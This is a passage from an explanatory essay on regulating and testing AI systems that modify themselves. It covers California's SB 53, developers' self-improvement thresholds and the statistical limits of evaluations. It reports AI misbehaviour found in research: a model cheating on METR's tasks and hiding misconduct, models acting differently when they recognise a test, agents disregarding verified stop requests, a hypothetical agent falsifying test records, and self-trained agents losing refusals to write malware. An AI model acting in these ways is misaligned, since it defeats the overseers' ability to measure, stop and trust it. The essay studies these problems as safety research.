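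Incident reporting would help only in some cases. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Alder's false test records might qualify if somebody discovered them and they were deceptive rather than mistaken.

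None of this lets California verify that a developer follows its framework. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, calls this the most serious weakness of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The essay defends the lack of detailed safety standards on the grounds that nobody yet knows which ones would work, but it compares the result to companies publishing financial accounts that no auditor checks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its first release under SB 53's transparency rules, people argued online about how to read the company's safety policy, and no auditor existed to settle the dispute.

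Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols, according to another law firm, Akerman. An auditor could therefore discover that Alder's laboratory skipped an assessment it had promised. But if the laboratory had promised very little in its framework, it could pass the audit with the fault still in place.

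### The developers' own thresholds

The state laws leave so much to the developers' frameworks that the contents of those frameworks matter a great deal. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. All three set thresholds for AI that does AI research, but they measure different things.

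Anthropic's version 2.2 had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It reached the higher one if it could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. It estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was

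35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

Anthropic promised a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning. At the lower threshold, it promised stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. At the higher threshold, it promised even stricter security.

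Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the new version also dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would now continue development if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The pause, which was the old policy's firmest consequence, therefore now depends on what other companies do.

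Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, rates a model's capability for self-improvement as "High" if the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The capability is "Critical" if the model is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must strengthen its security at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It must assess new frontier models it plans to release and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff use them. Significant changes in how it deploys an existing model can also require an assessment.

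Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches either threshold. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for tighter security and a review of the safety case before release. It also calls for this review before large-scale internal use, so a Google model in Alder's position could need one even if it were never released publicly.

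A laboratory that tripled its pace of progress for a year would have crossed Anthropic's old higher threshold and probably Google's lower one, but it would not have met the speed criterion for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold gain. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is starting a research programme on the subject, finds no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

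OpenAI's speed criterion also gives a late warning, because it is met only after progress has already sped up. Three months at five times the 2024 pace produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. By the time the company had confirmed the acceleration, it could already have trained Birch and be using it to build the next model. The alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but testers would first have to agree on what counts as one.

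### How much of AI development AI does

Developers mostly make their own measurements of how close they are to these thresholds. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning carries out under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that its own Claude models made the ratings. An article in the National Law Review repeats the 26% figure and also reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's code base by May 2026.

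Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, as a simple formula shows. If AI takes over a share p of the working time and does that share s times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI's share of the work is p = 0.26, research would speed up by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if AI finished that share instantly. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half the work, and OpenAI's fivefold criterion would require at least 80%. Claude writing 80% of the code does not meet that threshold, because writing code is only part of research.

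The formula is too simple to predict what a laboratory will do. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, which raises the true figure, but experiments may have to wait for computing power however quickly Claude designs them, which lowers it. The index also may not measure working time. Still, a high share of AI-led tasks is weak evidence of acceleration, and a developer could report a steep rise in that share while its models improved at nearly the same rate as before.

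The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed companies' disclosures in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It found in October that several laboratories report AI writing most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic.

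RAND's finding covers only what has been disclosed, which limits what it can establish. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI performs, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or which improvements came from AI's ideas. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies volunteer. It adds that the new transparency laws do not focus on indicators of progress in automating research. California's summaries, for example, cover the catastrophic risks of internal use but need not state how much faster the laboratory now works.

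RAND also points to a danger that does not depend on AI speeding up research. Research agents already have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. A compromised Alder could therefore corrupt Birch even if Alder had saved its laboratory no time.

### Proposals for closing the gap

The most direct response to the missing figures is a bill in the US Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced it in August 2026. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to track how well AI can conduct AI research on its own. Federal evaluations before release would have to test that ability directly. Evaluators could also request a developer's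 internal figures, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed and the methods behind them.

This would supply much of what RAND found missing, but only from developers that agree to take part. Harrigan's office stressed that participation in the evaluations would stay voluntary and the bill would impose no new mandates. CAISI would also need staff for this work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability.

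Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer, ideally with the same access as its safety staff, so they would get closer to the research itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to using them in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. California may require them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on this by November. He also signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators.

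An embedded evaluator could compare Alder's test records with the raw results in March, four months before Birch's release. An outside evaluator who arrived in July might receive only the records. Embedded evaluators also suit self-modifying systems, because someone present every week can examine versions that no longer exist by the time of an annual audit.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would place the check earlier still, as it called for safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, so it could justify a certificate. If the argument failed, training would stop before the laboratory had a finished model it wanted to use. But the developer would have to use tests of a half-trained Birch to argue about what Birch will become after further training. If Alder had run those tests,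 the case would also need evidence that Alder reports results correctly.

The National Law Review article suggests a simpler idea, which is to require documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build a successor. This would establish who was responsible, but it would be a weaker safeguard if the person approving Birch relied on Alder's summary of the evidence. The article warns that the current system may come to make the most consequential decisions about the next one.

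### Who evaluates the evaluators

Most of these proposals rely on outsiders, and the usual objection is that the outsiders depend on the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they are careful with companies so that they will be invited back. She asks what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

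A common fund would weaken evaluators' financial tie to the companies but would not give them access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as internal safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. METR's review of Anthropic shows why editorial control matters. Because of the company's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

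People also disagree about whether to make audits compulsory. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will otherwise test their models mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that organisations which test because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both concerns are plausible, but the case for compulsion is stronger here because a voluntary scheme leaves out any developer that prefers not to be examined, and a single such developer could build an Alder that no outsider had seen.

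Even if evaluators were independent and had access, they would still have little evidence. An embedded evaluator could count and time the tasks Alder led and recheck every test result Alder recorded. If the evaluator then found that research was moving three times as fast as before, the developers' frameworks would differ on whether the work had to stop.

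## What tests can show about one fixed version

Testing has some limits even when a system never modifies itself. Suppose that CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, never changes after January. Its weights, memory, tools, code and workflow all stay as they were when the evaluators examined it, and the evaluators are independent and have all the access they want. Their report would never go out of date, but it would still leave much unknown about how CodeBot behaves in use.

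### A test with no failures

The best result a behavioural evaluation can give is a long run of trials without a failure. Suppose evaluators give CodeBot n tasks, and CodeBot fails each one with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it passes them all is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a clean run would be surprising. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

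p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

For 10,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.03%. If customers then use CodeBot 100 million times, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures, and the clean test is compatible with any number from zero to about that many. If the true rate were 0.01%, customers would meet about 10,000 failures, and the evaluators would still have had a 37% chance of seeing none. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses, they would need about 300 million clean trials. A rate of 0.03% may be acceptable if the failure is clumsy code, but not if it is help with a weapon.

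The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 tasks are really 100 tasks, each reworded 100 times, CodeBot will tend to pass or fail all the rewordings of a task together. The true limit could then be closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000.

Another assumption is that test tasks and customer tasks come from the same distribution. Suppose CodeBot always fails on one obscure programming language, which appears in 1 of every 100,000 test tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would then find no failures about 90% of the time. If the language appears in 1 of every 1,000 customer tasks, customers will see 100,000 failures in 100 million uses, more than three times what the limit seemed to allow. Only a proof could cover every possible task, and computability theory rules out a general method for producing such proofs.

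### Searching for a failure

The assumption about distributions is least plausible when somebody wants CodeBot to fail. An attacker does not pick requests at random, so they may take only an afternoon to find a weakness that random testing would hit once in a billion trials. In red-teaming, testers imitate the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces represented the enemy.

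If a red-teamer gets CodeBot to write malware, CodeBot has that weakness, no matter how many other tests it passes. The red-teamer's success does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the weakness, because the attack was not a sample of ordinary use.

An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. The formula above does not apply because 10,000 failed attacks are not 10,000 random draws, and the red-teamer may have tried variations on one bad idea. Unless somebody has measured how reliably the search finds existing weaknesses, its failure does not limit how many could remain.

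Evaluators could measure it by planting known weaknesses in copies of CodeBot and counting how many the red team finds. Suppose the team finds 45 of 50, so it misses about 10%. If evaluators thought beforehand that the real CodeBot had an even chance of containing such a weakness, a fruitless search should lower their estimate to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If a team found only 10 of the 50 planted weaknesses, the same unsuccessful search would lower the estimate only to 44%. Even the better figure would be too optimistic if planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones.

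Published red-teaming reports rarely support a calculation like this. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. They also criticize most teams for attacking the model and neglecting the software and people around it. This omission is serious for self-modifying agents because their memory and tools can also fail.

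### Why a capability score is a lower bound

Capability tests measure how much a system can do. If CodeBot finds a security flaw without help, the test shows that it can. If it fails, it may still be able to find the flaw, because the evaluators may have worded the task badly, withheld a useful tool or given up too soon. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the system could do with better tools, better prompts or more effort.

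These conditions can matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, lost as much as 65% of their performance when researchers rephrased the questions. Using more computing power when a model answers also improves accuracy, so a score depends partly on the evaluator's budget. The developers' safety thresholds, however, require an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers' failure to get Critical performance out of a model does not show that it is below OpenAI's "Critical" level.

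Scores can also be too high, because a model may be repeating answers from memory if the questions and answers were in its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, which found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the problems, compared with 18% on similar tasks from other benchmarks. A success is good evidence of ability only if the system succeeded in the way the evaluators intended.

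METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

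METR (2026) scored the same attempts in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its behaviour are the same in every row. Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that took a shortcut but could have done the work. Counting it as success credits the model with weeks of engineering when it may only have found the answers. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

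METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, some of it from the company being evaluated.

### When a model can recognise a test

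Everything above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. It matters for certification only if the model also behaves differently as a result, so evaluators need to measure both the ability and its effect on behaviour.

Models' ability to tell evaluations from real use is fairly well established. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. It reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

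Like other capability tests, this measurement is sensitive to how researchers carry it out. An earlier benchmark had used the same questions for every model. When Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a pool of 20, some scores rose by up to 0.08. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in the scores given to real transcripts depended on which company's model had written the transcript, which should have been irrelevant. A model that can answer when asked also may never consider the matter unprompted.

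Researchers have looked in models' writing for unprompted signs that they think they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces under every condition. That is reassuring only if models write down what influences them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked this on six open models using a probe, a simple formula that scores whether a model's internal activity looks more like testing or real use. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But when each model answered 1,000 test prompts three times, at least 93.9% of its answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted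 which answers showed awareness.

Models may register the difference without mentioning it, or the probe may be detecting something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports the second explanation, reporting that such probes mostly respond to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. Even so, if a model behaves more cautiously whenever a prompt is laid out like a benchmark question, its test results will mislead a certifier whether or not the model has any notion of being tested.

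The evidence that behaviour really changes is more mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited the weights of three open models to strengthen or weaken reasoning about being tested. Before editing, the models showed such reasoning on 7% to 23% of prompts from a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then gave each version 150 harmful tasks that named real institutions, such as forging a university transcript, and counted how often it carried them out:

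| Model | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

Qwen3 did twice as much harm when Abdelnabi and Salem weakened its awareness of being tested, so an ordinary safety test might have made it look safer than it was. The other two models became slightly safer, so a test might have made them look worse than they were. The researchers take the Qwen3 result to mean that hidden reasoning about tests had been suppressing harmful behaviour. The increase in harm could also be partly a side effect of the editing, since Qwen3's compliance also rose a little when they strengthened its awareness.

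*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, used a simpler method that does not involve editing weights. It added a sentence to each prompt stating that the prompt was part of a test, and the bias fell sharply in almost all the models. This shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes it is being tested, although a model that has been told about a test is in a different position from one that has to infer it.

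If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, extra trials may not make the zero-failure bound more useful. Ten thousand recognisable trials limit only its failure rate in recognisable tests, and a million would limit that rate more tightly without limiting the rate in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

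Evaluators have two partial remedies. One is to adjust the model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as it would in use. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add certain annotations to its code mainly during evaluations, then suppressed the difference with an adjustment derived from the model before that training. They knew exactly what behaviour they had trained into the model, whereas an evaluator of a commercial model would not. The adjustment also requires access to the model's internals. The other remedy is to build tests from real work, as in a recent shutdown test.

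### What a shutdown test measures

Most safety tests measure harmful output, not controllability. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested one part of controllability directly. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model under test did next. A real operator's request carried a digital signature, so the model could check that it was genuine. They counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed stopping, refused, or went on with the task.

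The test covered seven models and 150 recordings, 50 each from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Each model received six differently worded requests at each of ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. Across all seven models, non-compliance averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Individual models varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%, while Qwen 3.8 27B disregarded 0.9% of requests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, so a certificate based on SWE-bench alone would have missed most of Qwen's non-compliance.

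Some models checked the signature, received confirmation and carried on anyway. In the real sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. The most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion of the request. This came mostly from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine.

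Four of the seven models had no failures at all on the real sessions, in 3,000 trials each. If those trials were independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But the trials came from only 50 sessions, and a model's 60 responses within one session are probably alike. Counting each session as a single trial gives a limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The right figure lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5.8%, and the experiment cannot show where. The study's error bars do not help when no failures were observed, because Biyani and colleagues calculate them by repeatedly resampling the observed tasks, and if those tasks contain no failures, neither will any resample. For one model with no failures in 300 trials, the published interval therefore runs from 0.0% to 0.0%.

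The real sessions made the test harder to recognise. Two other models scored transcripts on how much they looked like an evaluation. The shutdown transcripts from real sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from genuine use. Transcripts from the benchmarks scored 0.95 or more.

Compliance also depended on the software around the model. In an earlier round, the researchers sent the same requests as plain text, with no way for the agents to verify them. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 23% in that round, compared with 0% when it could check signatures, and Qwen's was 47.5%, compared with 11.7%. When the researchers placed unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. So without the signature check, the models that obeyed their operators most reliably were often the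 easiest for somebody else to stop. The weights were the same in both rounds, but an agent with the checking tool is a different version from one without it, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

Of the five abilities in the definition of controllability (inspect, correct, restrict, stop, roll back), the test concerns only stopping, and only whether the agent cooperates. An operator who can cut the power does not need the agent's cooperation, and an agent may announce that it has stopped while processes it started are still running. The researchers point out that their test does not cover attempts to prevent a stop request from being issued. It also covers only goals that the agents received in their instructions, not goals they might have acquired in training. Inspection and rollback depend largely on what the operator has built and kept, such as the logs and the saved January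 weights, so testers would need to examine the operator too.

### The case for testing

Testing is still useful, because these limits apply almost entirely to tests that find no fault. When a test does find a fault, the fault is real. Biyani and colleagues did not need a random sample of stop requests to show that some agents verify a request and then disregard it. METR learned from its own tests, and from incidents that OpenAI shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. A developer can work on such faults once it knows about them.

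METR even found this reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's checks caught fairly obvious misconduct, they would probably also have caught something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This argument uses natural faults to judge how well the search worked, much as the red-teaming example used planted weaknesses. It has the same flaw, since obvious faults are the easy ones to find. METR accepts that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a conventional evaluation before release cannot distinguish that case from real improvement.

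Tests can also compare versions, which is often easier than measuring one version on its own. If the same tasks are unrealistic in the same way for an old model and a new one, much of the distortion cancels out. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, although the newer model's time horizon could have been anywhere between 75 and 350 minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise argues from the model's similarity to Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. However, any error in the old assessment carries over to the new one, and errors accumulate when a developer repeats the comparison after every update. The distortion also cancels only if it affects both versions alike. Li and colleagues found newer models better at recognising tests, so a new model could appear safer partly because it recognises them better.

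Inconclusive results can also justify caution. In 2025, Anthropic could not establish that Claude 4 Opus had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but further testing might have shown that it had. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards anyway, and that OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5. Both companies took into account that a capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

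A test gives stronger grounds for refusing an agent than for approving it. Suppose a regulator permits an agent only if it disregards fewer than 1% of genuine stop requests on a published set of tasks. An agent that disregarded 11.7%, as Qwen did on Terminal-Bench, would fail. Its developer could not overturn the result by arguing that real users behave differently, because the rule applies only to the published tasks. If an agent passed, the regulator would still have to decide how far to trust it on other tasks.

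## How self-made changes alter behaviour that was tested

A frozen CodeBot would keep the failure rate it had when it was tested. Researchers can check whether a self-modifying agent's failure rate changes by testing it, letting it improve itself, and running the same test again. Shao and colleagues ran such experiments on all four components that an agent can change: weights, memory, tools and workflow. In most of the experiments, the agent practised on ordinary work such as programming, and nobody tried to corrupt it. They found safety problems in every component, though the causes differed and some comparisons were much better controlled than others.

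### Weights

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, with versions trained by Absolute-Zero on coding problems the models had invented themselves. They sent both versions plainly worded harmful requests, 400 from the benchmark HarmBench and more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench, and each benchmark's classifier model judged the answers. Every self-trained version gave fewer safe answers than its original. A Llama model with 70 billion weights also became less safe on 2,000 tests of agent behaviour after training on planning tasks that language models had generated.

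To see how safety declined over time, the researchers repeated the training on two of the 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers trended downwards, and no single update accounted for the decline. A certificate based on the first test would have become gradually less accurate as training continued.

The self-made problems contained no explicitly harmful material, so the models did not learn harm from examples in them. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training, which developers usually add late, is shallow, and that further training on almost anything can disturb it. Their experiments did not test this explanation. Some of the starting models were "base" models, which have not had the later training that teaches an assistant to refuse, so their safeguards were weak even before self-training weakened them further.

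SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and trains itself with the help of a second model, which acts as a tutor and sets harder tasks as the agent improves. Shao and colleagues gave the agent 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, before and after this training. GPT-4o judged whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and fixed rules determined whether it had done it. Unsafe intentions became more common in most risk categories. The original agent had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but the trained one followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. A plausible reason is that the training rewards finishing tasks, which the agent can't do if it refuses them.

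### Memory

SE-Agent, a different system despite its name, changes only its memory. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through 50 ordinary software problems three times, summarising what had worked. They then gave it the 160 requests for malware in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. It refused 159 requests (99.4%) before the practice and 87 (54.4%) afterwards. The attack success rate, the share of requests that produced what the judge counted as working malicious code, rose from 0.6% (1 request) to 20.6% (33 requests). The other 40 requests after the practice presumably produced code that was irrelevant, incomplete or poor.

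The weights were identical in both tests, so the drop in refusals must have come from what the model read. Both the memories and the prompt's instructions had changed. Before the practice, the prompt did little more than describe the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also included an instruction to use strategies from past successes to complete the current task. That instruction might lower refusals whatever the memories contain. A third test, with the same instruction and irrelevant memories, would have separated the two effects. Separating them matters less for certifying the agent than for explaining the drop, since an agent that learns from memory needs some instruction to use it.

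The refund agent from the opening section shows how a memory can mislead an agent without making it less cautious in general. Shao and colleagues simulated one with Qwen2.5-72B. One copy of the model played the customers, another answered them using stored cases, and a rating of each answer went into the agent's memory. They gave the agent 10 test queries every 10 rounds, for 100 rounds. Its unsafe rate stayed stable until round 60 and then jumped. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. An evaluator who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning. Unlike the gradual decline in Absolute-Zero, this change was sudden, and more frequent testing helps only if a test happens to come soon after the bad experience.

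To compare models, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new query for which the action that had worked before was wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and breathing exercises had earned good feedback before, and the agent recommended them to a user who had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judged the answers of seven leading models. No model gave an unsafe answer without the memories, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8%. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, even though Gemini was also one of the judges. The test measured how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often a working agent acquires one.

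### Tools and workflow

An agent can also write a tool for a safe job and later use it for a dangerous one. In each of 25 cases, Shao and colleagues first gave an agent a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and let it save the tool it wrote. They then gave it a similar but sensitive task, such as unpacking an archive with a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task unsafely. Across eight models, the unsafe rate averaged 65.5% and ranged from 56% to 76%. In some failures the tool was vulnerable, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the checks the new situation required. The experiment had no condition without a stored tool, so it cannot show how many of these failures the reuse caused.

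Agents can also turn strangers' code into tools. In one study, researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. An agent failed if it did not refuse. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the samples and the worst 0.27%. If the agent's own judgement decided which tools to accept, the false acceptance rate would be about 93% at best. The study tested resistance to an attack, using models that had not changed beforehand.

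In the workflow experiment, AFlow began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran its search for 20 rounds on programming exercises. The winning workflow used the model to generate three independent solutions and then combined them. Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing about this workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues traced the change to the combining step, which tended to select the more detailed solution. When one attempt only printed a message and another contacted an attacker's server, the step selected the second.

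A short calculation shows how much damage selection alone could do. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the combining step passes on a refusal only if all three attempts refuse. The workflow would then refuse with probability

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

The measured rate was 5.6%. The close match to the formula's prediction may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, which would make refusals more common than predicted. Still, a workflow can lose most of its refusals even when the model inside it is as likely to refuse each attempt as before, so testing that model separately would not detect the loss.

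### Later experiments, including some without a decline

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. Their report comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also led the original work, and the two teams overlap, so it is not an independent replication. It uses the same design of 40 memory cases, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers with or without the misleading memories. The unsafe rates of the other ten fell within these ranges:

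| Scenario | Without memories | With misleading memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

The customer-service result is the clearest, since nearly all of the harm appeared with the memories. In sales, these ten models already gave unsafe answers in at least 40% of cases without memories, so memory made an existing fault worse. The original study found no unsafe answers without memories. Different models or stricter judging could explain the discrepancy, and it is a reason to be cautious about the exact rates.

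Claude's result shows that a misleading memory need not change behaviour, at least on these cases. If the 40 cases were independent, the 95% upper limit on Claude's failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%. GPT-5.2 also gave no unsafe answers in finance, but the memories raised its rate of unsafe answers in customer service from 0% to 100%, so a certifier could not have inferred its result in one domain from its result in the other.

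In the tool experiments, Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases, and agents adopted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. They report a rate of zero for every model before self-modification. This baseline is not very informative, because they count a failure only when an agent reuses a stored tool or adopts an outside project, so an agent that does neither cannot fail.

They also let agents built on the OpenClaw software rewrite their own core settings while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They saw no clear decline in safety and concluded that such interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". This conclusion is tentative, but the result is evidence against the idea that every self-modification makes an agent less safe.

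### Harm with and without an attacker

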